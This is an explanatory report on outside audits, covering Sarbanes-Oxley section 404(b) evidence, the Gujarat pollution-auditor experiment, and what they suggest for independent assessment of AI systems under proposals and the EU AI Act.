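US law requires larger listed companies to pay an outsider to check their own assessment of their financial controls, and it exempts smaller ones. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of companies and estimate the cost and benefit of the outside check in dollars. The records on Boeing's representatives are much poorer, and nobody knows how many dangerous designs they caught or what it would have cost the FAA to catch the rest.

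The requirement comes from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies had caused heavy losses for thousands of shareholders and employees.

### Sections 404(a) and 404(b)

Section 404 concerns a company's internal controls over financial reporting, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. For example, a company may bar the employee who approves a payment from also recording it in the books. A "material weakness" is a gap in these controls large enough to let a serious error into the published accounts.

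Under section 404(a), managers must assess the controls every year and publish their conclusion. If they know of even one material weakness, they cannot call the controls effective. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them, which accountants call an attestation. The auditor already checks whether figures in the accounts, such as revenue, are right, even at companies exempt from 404(b). The attestation adds a check on whether the company's own procedures would have caught a wrong figure.

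The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, applied both parts from November 2004 to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $75 million. Smaller companies had to start their own assessments in 2007, and Congress permanently exempted them from attestation in 2010. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) exempted certain companies with low revenue, such as biotechnology firms that don't yet have a product to sell.

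### Why the $75 million line helps researchers

Economists can estimate the effect of the attestation rule by comparing companies just above and just below the size threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, except that the law treats them differently. Suppose audit fees average $400,000 just below the threshold and $600,000 just above it. The rule probably explains the jump, because the difference in size is too small to do so. Comparing all attested companies with all exempt ones would be misleading, because the attested ones are mostly larger and have better finance departments.

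The design fails if companies choose their side of the line. A company near $75 million could buy back some shares, or its founder could hold on to more of them, to keep the float low. The companies just below the line would then include an unusual number that wanted to avoid the audit, perhaps because their controls were poor. If nobody is avoiding the rule, the number of companies should change smoothly across the line. Bunching just below it suggests avoidance, and the amount of bunching gives some indication of how much companies would pay to avoid the audit. Dharmapala (2016) looked for this pattern in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*. The published version, *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, uses floats that Dharmapala extracted from company filings for 1993 to 2015.

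The estimate also applies only to companies near the $75 million threshold. The textbook chapter *Regression discontinuity designs* points out that the SEC may have picked that threshold because costs and benefits were about equal there. In that case, researchers would find almost no net effect, even if much larger companies gained a great deal.

### What the check costs

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the line to study the first years of the rule. To keep avoidance from distorting his results, he sorted companies by their float in 2002, before anyone knew where the line would be. He collected the floats by hand, and the textbook chapter reproduces 7,214 yearly records from his data. He found that Section 404 raised audit fees and made reported earnings more conservative, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

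That result is weaker evidence against outside checks than it seems. In those years small US companies could put off all of section 404, so the comparison combines the cost of the managers' own assessment with the cost of the auditor's. Foreign companies below $700 million could delay only the attestation, so they are a better test of what the outside check does. Setting up controls for the first time is also expensive. And a company's 2002 float is a less reliable guide each year to whether it has to comply. The textbook's replot of a later study, which used the same floats with data up to 2009, shows no obvious jump at the line.

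For *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. The median increase was $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditor for an early look at their controls, and $47,000 the year after.

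Companies often lose the exemption because they have grown, and auditors charge bigger companies more anyway, so the rule probably did not cause the whole $219,000. The GAO controlled for revenue in a second analysis of 96 companies and found that those subject to attestation paid 19% more than exempt ones. But revenue is only a rough measure of how hard a company is to audit, and the GAO warns that its sample does not represent all US companies. Auditors also don't itemise attestation on their bills, so every estimate of its cost is inferred from the total bill.

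Four accounting professors, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reported a much larger effect. Among companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, those that complied paid 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher overheads. The overhead figure is hard to believe, because a company with overheads of $20 million would be spending an extra $5 million a year, whereas one biotechnology company told the GAO it expected $400,000 in extra internal costs. Companies above the line probably differed in other ways too, since the largest in the sample were five times the size of the smallest.

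The 50% and 13% figures are easier to reconcile, because an extra $219,000 is about 13% of a $1.7 million audit bill and 50% of a $440,000 one. Supporters of the rule had expected the cost to fall with practice. The professors found that it fell in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly its early level once regulators pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly.

### Weaknesses that exempt companies did not report

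Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the cost of the control problems that auditors would have found at firms exempt from auditor attestation. Their sample had 5,302 exempt firms, according to freewritings.law's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation Real Costs* (2018). They estimated that 9.3% of the exempt firms that called their controls effective were wrong, and that attestation would have cut this to 5.8%.

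From 2007 to 2014, the exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees. Ge and colleagues compared this saving with $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that did not fix their weaknesses, and $935 million in market value declines that were delayed because investors did not know about the problems.

Adding the two losses together would be a mistake, because most of the $935 million moved from one investor to another. If a share worth $8 sells for $10 because the company hid a weakness, the buyer loses $2 and the seller gains it. That is unfair to the buyer, and it may make investors warier of every small company. It is fairer to compare the $719 million with the full cost of attestation, including staff time. The GAO read an older survey as showing that auditors' fees made up almost half of what attested companies spent on section 404. Doubling the $388 million gives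 $776 million, slightly more than the loss. But doubling overstates the cost of attestation, because exempt companies still have to pay for their managers' own assessment. The benefit was therefore probably larger than the cost, but not by as much as the headline figures suggest.

Even this depends on identifying the misreporters correctly. Nobody had audited the companies' controls, so Ge and colleagues could only infer which companies had hidden weaknesses. Badly run companies may both overlook weaknesses and earn less, in which case an auditor could not have recovered all of the $719 million.

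Other researchers found no benefit. The four professors on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found no evidence that companies that complied made fewer corrections to past accounts. Their paper, *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024), found no measurable decline in the quality of controls or accounts after the 2020 exemption. That exemption mainly covered companies with little revenue to misstate, so the finding may not hold for larger businesses. *SOX after Ten Years*, an earlier review of the research, concluded that financial reporting had apparently improved since the Act, but found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause.

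### What auditors miss and companies leave unrepaired

Auditors of financial controls have access that AI assessors rarely get, and they still miss many problems. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had criticised the controls at only 34% of these companies before the problem became public. They had given the others favourable opinions, which they revised afterwards. In another study the GAO cites, auditors had reported material weaknesses before 36 of 127 frauds. Both figures understate what auditors achieve, because a weakness that a company repairs before the year ends may never appear in a report.

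Managers are more candid about ineffective controls than the usual argument about incentives would predict. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) gives the share of companies whose managers reported them.

| Main size group | Attestation required? | Ineffective controls in an average recent year | Ineffective four years running, to 2024 |
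|---|---|---|---|
| Float of $700 million or more | Yes | 5% | 0.4% |
| $75 million to $700 million, with at least $100 million in revenue | Yes | 16% | 4% |
| Smaller float or lower revenue | No | 42% | 25% |

More than two-fifths of the exempt companies admitted that their controls were ineffective, without an auditor's opinion forcing them to. But a quarter of them had made the same admission four years in a row. Having an outsider find the weakness at these companies adds nothing, because it is already known. An auditor's annual criticism might shame some into fixing it. Others probably can't afford a second accountant, and a larger audit bill would leave them less money to hire one.

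### The measured figures in the decision rule

These studies provide figures for the inequality p × d × a × L + B > C. Among exempt companies that call their controls effective, the chance of a hidden weakness (p) is 9.3%. Attestation removes about 38% of these cases, which can serve as d. If every company repairs what the auditor finds (a = 1), the check has a 3.5% chance of preventing a loss. If the check costs $219,000 (C) and we leave out the value of trust (B = 0), it breaks even when the loss (L) is about $6.3 million.

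| Public float | Fee as a share of float | Break-even loss | Break-even loss as a share of float |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.44% | $6.3 million | 12.5% |
| $500 million | 0.04% | $6.3 million | 1.3% |
| $2 billion | 0.01% | $6.3 million | 0.3% |

To make the check worth its cost, a hidden weakness would have to destroy an eighth of the smallest company's market value, but only a third of one per cent of the largest's. The table exaggerates this difference, since auditors charge large companies more and large companies have fewer weaknesses. But much of the work in an audit is the same whatever the company's size, and the GAO found that the burden was proportionally heavier for smaller companies.

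The calculation also treats the loss as the company's own. Ge and colleagues note that shareholders of every exempt company gain from the lower fees, while the losses fall only on shareholders of the few that misreport. Many of those shareholders bought their shares after the managers decided against an attestation, so nobody consulted them. In 2024 fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to have an attestation. The SEC infers that most companies consider it poor value, but adds that they may ignore benefits to people outside the company, such as greater confidence among investors generally.

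### The proposal to exempt most companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to raise the threshold for attestation to a float of $2 billion, and to exempt every company for its first five years on the market. The change would exempt 1,596 companies from attestation, about 60% of those that must now comply. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that auditors stand to lose more than $400 million in fees. That is roughly $250,000 per company, which is consistent with the GAO's estimate. The proposal still awaited approval in September.

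The SEC argues that these companies have stronger controls than those already exempt, and that analysts and large investors watch them. It also notes that the companies still subject to attestation would account for 93.5% of the total public float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that about 81% of the companies the SEC analysed would go without attestation by default under the proposal.

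The table shows that cost is a weak argument for exempting a company worth $1.5 billion. A better argument is that such companies seldom have weak controls, but auditors were testing them in the years when they built that record. The five-year exemption, which would cover newly listed companies of any size, is even harder to defend. On average, 4% of newly listed companies with the existing exemption had to make a material correction to their accounts for each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of established mid-sized companies and 1.5% of the largest. In *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (Ho, 2026), Ro Sokhi, a partner at the accounting firm UHY, says that OpenAI and Anthropic would need no attestation for 60 months after listing. Under the current rules, they would generally need one by their second annual report.

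### What accountants have that AI assessors lack

An accountant checking whether a company booked a sale in the right year can look up the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Sector* describes two common sets of principles, one for preparing accounts and one for auditing them. An assessor has no comparable rule for how many wrong polyp counts a hospital's report summariser may produce.

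Accountants also need a licence to sign an audit, whereas in most places anybody can sell an AI audit. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue the auditor, but it is often unclear whether an AI assessor has a legal duty to anyone except the client. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, auditors of US listed companies have had their own regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work, sets auditing standards and punishes those who break them. Singapore's accreditation of five AI testing firms is a small step towards similar oversight.

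Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and already worked under detailed rules, licences and the threat of lawsuits. It still approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The threat of ruin applied to the whole firm, and it may have had less effect on the partners whose own careers depended on keeping Enron happy.

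Congress created the PCAOB because the audit profession had largely policed itself. The board has recently become less active, bringing 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, while its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that it has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the company's board, instead of its executives, responsible for hiring the auditor. But the company still pays its auditor, and researchers have since tested this arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

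## An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 2009 and 2010, four economists changed how several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat obtained their outside environmental audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares these factories with others that kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Factories were assigned to the two groups at random, so the comparison is cleaner than any available from research on company accounts.

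### How factories bought their audits

In 1995 farmers went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this evaluation.) In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to hire outside auditors. An audit team spent about a day at each factory in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

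The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reporting. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row.

But the factory picked the auditor and negotiated the price. Factories reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800 in travel, sampling and laboratory work. Some people in the trade said a report could be bought for $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

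### What the researchers changed

The sample was 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly in textiles. The new system applied to 233 of them, and the other 240 kept the old one. It differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
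- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew this could happen, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the bottom quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

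The main results cover eight pollutants. Three were in chimney gases: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particulates (dust and soot). The other five were measures of waste water, such as ammonia and the amount of oxygen the waste would use up in a river.

### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's readings at the same outlet, usually taken within a few weeks of the audit.

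The legal limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements did. Honest readings could also bunch just below the limit if factories cleaned their smoke only enough to pass, to save money, or if officials had set the limit where most factories already were, but then the repeat measurements would have bunched there too. In the repeat measurements, 59% of factories were over the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' readings.

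Random day-to-day variation in pollution would spread the auditors' readings out rather than cluster them just under the limit. Some of the repeat measurements were also far lower than the auditors tended to report, which suggests that auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring, even at clean factories.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
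| All pollutants: within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Particulates: just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates: just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Each factory had several readings, so this is not the share of factories. The new system cut that figure by roughly 80%, to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, as the particulate readings show.

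These figures also give a rough value for d, which in the earlier decision rule is the chance that an assessor finds a fault that exists. Under the old system, 44% of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only 15% as over, so they disclosed at most about a third of the violations. Under the new system they disclosed up to about 85%, without having been given better instruments or training.

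In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if they came from a factory under the new system. The difference therefore can't be explained by honest firms volunteering for the experiment. This is probably the paper's most important result for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by hiring reputable assessors.

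### How much pollution fell

When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

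The average depends heavily on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. However, they had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, because those factories had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

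The worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up, because the regulator rarely punished smaller violations. When inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. In the decision rule, a (the chance of a fix) stayed low for these factories even though d had risen.

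The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, including pollution equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They call these numbers "far from definitive", and their estimate of what the factories spent on cleaning up is incomplete.

### Which of the four changes mattered

Factories under the new system got the whole package of changes, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so nobody can say how much would have changed if the factories had only stopped paying their auditors. The experiment therefore doesn't quite prove that the client shouldn't pay the auditor, though people often cite it as proof.

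Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would have been weak alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps an auditor win business, even with checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Pollution reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began at the start of the second year, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump. There is more tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. Auditors working under the old system became more accurate after the colleges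 had rechecked one of their factories.

### What the state kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's consent and didn't take effect until January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed price for audits.

In 2019, four years into the reform, 3ie found that the repeat measurements at factories had stopped and that officials were only reading the auditors' reports. No official would give a reason. 3ie suspected a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. This is a serious gap because a factory can still bribe an auditor it didn't choose, and without repeat measurements the board can't tell whether the gains have lasted.

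Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but did not adopt it. India issued national rules on environmental auditing in 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects to auditors at random and bar auditors with financial or family ties to a project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that factories can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules don't address the conflict of interest this payment creates. The state boards that have to act on the audit reports had almost half their posts vacant.

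### External but not independent

Gujarat's auditors were third parties by the usual definition, but they weren't independent, and their reports misled anyone who believed them.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the experiment to argue that companies should not select or directly pay the people who audit their AI. They say an outside audit may work no differently from an internal one if the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope, and little happens afterwards. They looked at ten third-party audit schemes in other fields, from organic food to nursing homes. In all six that relied on private auditors, the audited party chose and paid them. They also cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspectors favour lenient ones.

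Raji and colleagues take their AI examples from hiring software. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and handled the publicity. Another vendor, Pymetrics, helped frame the questions its auditors would ask. They would prefer a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the full set of Gujarat reforms for AI, though it draws mainly on the oversight of company auditors and the fees that drug makers pay for reviews. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund. A separate administrator would assign the assessors and pay them for completing agreed work, whatever they concluded. An oversight body would review a random selection of assessments, along with risky or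 disputed ones. A company could object to an assessor who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it could not pick a more lenient one. A proposed US clearinghouse would also assign and pay AI evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues are more willing to let clients pay their auditors, and suggest that publishing the terms of the audit and following industry standards may improve quality. These steps are reasonable, but Gujarat already had certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification, and its experience gives reason to doubt that rules will work if clients can still switch auditors.

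Assigning assessors has drawbacks too. According to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), public appointment adds bureaucracy, which may delay audits and limit their supply. It also doesn't remove every conflict of interest, since an appointed auditor may still sell the company other services.

### What could be rechecked in AI

The biggest difference between auditing factories and assessing AI systems is that pollution has an agreed measure. The college staff could test the same chimney with the same equipment and procedure. If the auditor had reported 140 milligrams and they found 300, the auditor needed to explain the difference. Two competent, honest testers of a chatbot may choose different prompts and reach different conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues accept that some questions have no reliable method yet, and want assessors to disclose when this is the case.

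Some claims about AI can still be checked like a pollution reading, by repeating the measurement. Suppose an auditor reports that a CV-screening tool selects women at 0.85 times the rate of men. A second team can run the same applications through the same version and see whether it gets 0.85. It can also repeat a test of a hospital's report summariser if specialists have written an answer key. Repeating the tests would at least catch an assessor who never ran them, and auditors skipping tests seems to have been a large part of the problem in Gujarat. It wouldn't show that the applications were a fair sample or that 0.85 was good enough.

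A regulator could also look for bunching. If the law set a minimum ratio of 0.80, it would be suspicious for most audits to report between 0.80 and 0.82. But those results could be accurate, because developers can tune a tool until it barely passes, much as a factory can clean its smoke just enough to comply. The regulator would still have to repeat some of the tests.

For broader judgments, such as whether a company's safeguards are adequate, a reviewer can examine the assessor's evidence and reasoning but has no true value to compare the judgment with, so an accuracy bonus is impossible. Paying for each fault found would be a poor substitute, because it rewards false alarms, and Kalkar and colleagues rule it out.

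Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and more volunteers than it needed, and auditing a factory took about three days of visits a year. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and an assessor may need weeks to understand one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to learn a client's business. They also note that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate in a market with a few prominent firms, but they conclude from recent American history that reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

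The factories also had to worry about their regulator. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off power or water to about one in ten of them. By contrast, if the seller of a CV-screening tool gets a bad report from its own assessor, it can often keep the report private and hire another assessor.

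## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025) and will take full effect in 2028. Every system that the Act classes as high-risk will need a conformity assessment to show that it meets legal requirements before it is sold. In most cases the developer can carry out the assessment, so the seller of a CV-screening tool, for example, won't have to hire an outside assessor.

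The EU AI Act does not require an external assessment for AI that underwrites loans or decides who qualifies for social benefits. Kahn (2026) reported otherwise in the Fortune article *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, writing that AI for these purposes and for determining medical care must undergo an "external" assessment. That is true of much medical software, but mainly because of the EU's older law on medical devices.

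### Who checks which system

An AI system is high-risk under the Act in either of two cases. The first is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. These include biometrics, employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. The second is when the system is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

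The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules on who does the checking. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the part on products and postponed the dates.

| System | Example | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | CV screening, credit scoring | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
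| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Face recognition | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Face recognition | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Medical software | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, although an authority can still prove otherwise.

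The rules were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council delayed them because the standards, the official guidance and the national authorities were all late. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, though developers must make those meant for public authorities comply by August 2030. A company that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it without an assessment until it significantly changes the design.

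### The developer's own assessment

The whole procedure for self-assessment, in *Annex VI*, takes up less than a page. The forty-person company that sells the CV-screening tool would have to do three things:

- Verify that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. This system is the company's set of procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and dealing with faults.
- Examine the tool's technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things, so the company would ask whether its training data included enough people over fifty and whether a recruiter can overrule a score.
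- Check that the way its staff built the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

The company then signs a declaration that the tool complies. Annex VI does not prohibit the engineer who built the tool from doing all three checks. US bank regulators were stricter in their 2011 guidance, in which they generally expected validators to have had no part in building the model.

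The EU AI Act lets small companies use a simplified form for the technical documentation and simplify some parts of the quality management system. This will save them money, but an authority would examine the same documentation if somebody complained about the tool.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, the developer can avoid this by describing the expected changes in its original documentation, much as an American maker of medical devices can in a change plan. The FDA has to authorise the device maker's plan, but the CV-screening company would approve its own plan.

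According to the part of the Act's preamble in DATUREX's *Recital 125*, lawmakers relied heavily on developers and limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, and these AI systems pose different risks. A laboratory that tests the safety of lifts has no obvious advantage in judging whether a hiring tool is fair. This is a good reason to wait for better assessors, but it doesn't show that developers can be trusted to check their own systems.

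The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law. It must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm, and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the extra work. The first may be hard to judge, because developers don't have to publish their assessments.

### What a notified body examines

Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned fans in a stadium's camera footage. This is remote biometric identification, so the company may need an assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes the procedure.

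The notified body first assesses the company's quality management system and then the software's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the company's training and testing data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the company's don't satisfy it. It can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after exhausting every other reasonable way of checking.

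If the software fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and explain why. If the training data are the reason, the company must retrain the model before reapplying. If the software passes, the company must report any later change that could affect compliance. The notified body then audits the company periodically and may retest the software during those audits.

Few of the outside AI assessors described so far had this much access or power. In the earlier decision rule, access to the data should raise d (the chance of finding a fault), and the power to block a sale should bring a (the chance of a fix) close to 1.

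The incentives are less reassuring, because the company normally chooses and pays the notified body, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The company must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified bodies have to tell one another about refusals. These rules make it harder to try another body after a bad result, but a company can still start with the one reputed to be the most lenient.

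For some systems, the company cannot choose its notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. The 2026 amendments add a similar rule for biometric systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, and for many that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for assessing these systems. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. As under Gujarat's reform, the developer doesn't appoint its assessor, but in the EU it still pays the assessor directly.

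### A standard in place of an assessor

The stadium company can avoid the notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards covering the Act's requirements for the software. Where standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications", and applying those has the same effect. If the company has applied only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor common specifications exist, it must go to a notified body. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body's check is compulsory only for the restricted part.

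A published standard thus replaces an outside check. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how many faults each would remove. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such systems still have a serious fault after their developers' ordinary tests. If a notified body finds 40% of these faults and always gets them fixed, 6 faulty systems reach the market. Self-assessment is then equally safe only if following the standard also reduces the number to 6. These figures are invented, but the same comparison applies with any values.

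A standard with a detailed test method might achieve this. One that mainly requires procedures and records probably wouldn't, judging by the FDA's finding that appraising a company can't replace a review of its product. The company also decides for itself whether it has applied the standard in full. If it reads the standard carelessly, it could leave a fault in the software and also be excused from the check that might have found it.

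For now the choice is theoretical. In July 2026, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, published EN 18286 (called prEN 18286 in draft), the first standard written to support the Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That citation made EN 18286 the first harmonised standard under the Act.

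But EN 18286 covers quality management. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17, which concerns how the developer runs its business. The choice for biometric systems depends on standards for the system itself, on subjects such as data and accuracy. A stadium company that fully followed EN 18286 would still have needed a notified body in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as part of a broader suite, so the choice will become available only when the Commission has cited the other relevant standards.

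The supply of notified bodies is uncertain too. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Each body can assess only the types of AI that an authority has designated it to assess, and generative AI and image-processing systems have separate codes. If both standards and suitable notified bodies are still missing in December 2027, the developer of a new biometric system may have no lawful way to sell it.

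### AI inside regulated products

For products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law, and that procedure also covers the AI requirements. Emergency triage is in Annex III, so on that basis alone the developer of the hospital triage tool in the earlier example could do its own assessment. But the tool is probably also a medical device of a kind that a notified body must assess. The 2026 amendments make clear that the product law's procedure applies in such cases.

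Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until those are available, a toy maker that could otherwise have checked its own product would need a notified body for a toy containing high-risk AI.

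The amendments removed machinery from this procedure. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

To increase the supply of assessors, the EU lets notified bodies that already work under the product laws check the AI requirements for 18 months from 27 July 2026 if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. The AI requirements for products don't apply until August 2028, so the temporary permission will mainly help manufacturers who want to finish their assessments early.

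### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Many companies hold or are considering a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, but the certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the Act. The standard came out in December 2023, and in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that it was not fully aligned with the final law, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Standards writers therefore drafted EN 18286 separately. The draft included tables that match its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company should be able to reuse some of the work it did for certification.

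The more basic limitation is that the certifier examines the organisation rather than the tool. Suppose the CV-screening company has a written procedure that requires a bias test before every release. The certifier checks the records and finds that staff ran the test each time and a manager approved the result. But the procedure lets the tool pass even if it selects women at half the rate of men. The company has followed its procedure, and a rejected applicant may still have a good claim of discrimination. A certificate for EN 18286 would have a similar weakness, since a company can have good procedures and still produce a bad tool.

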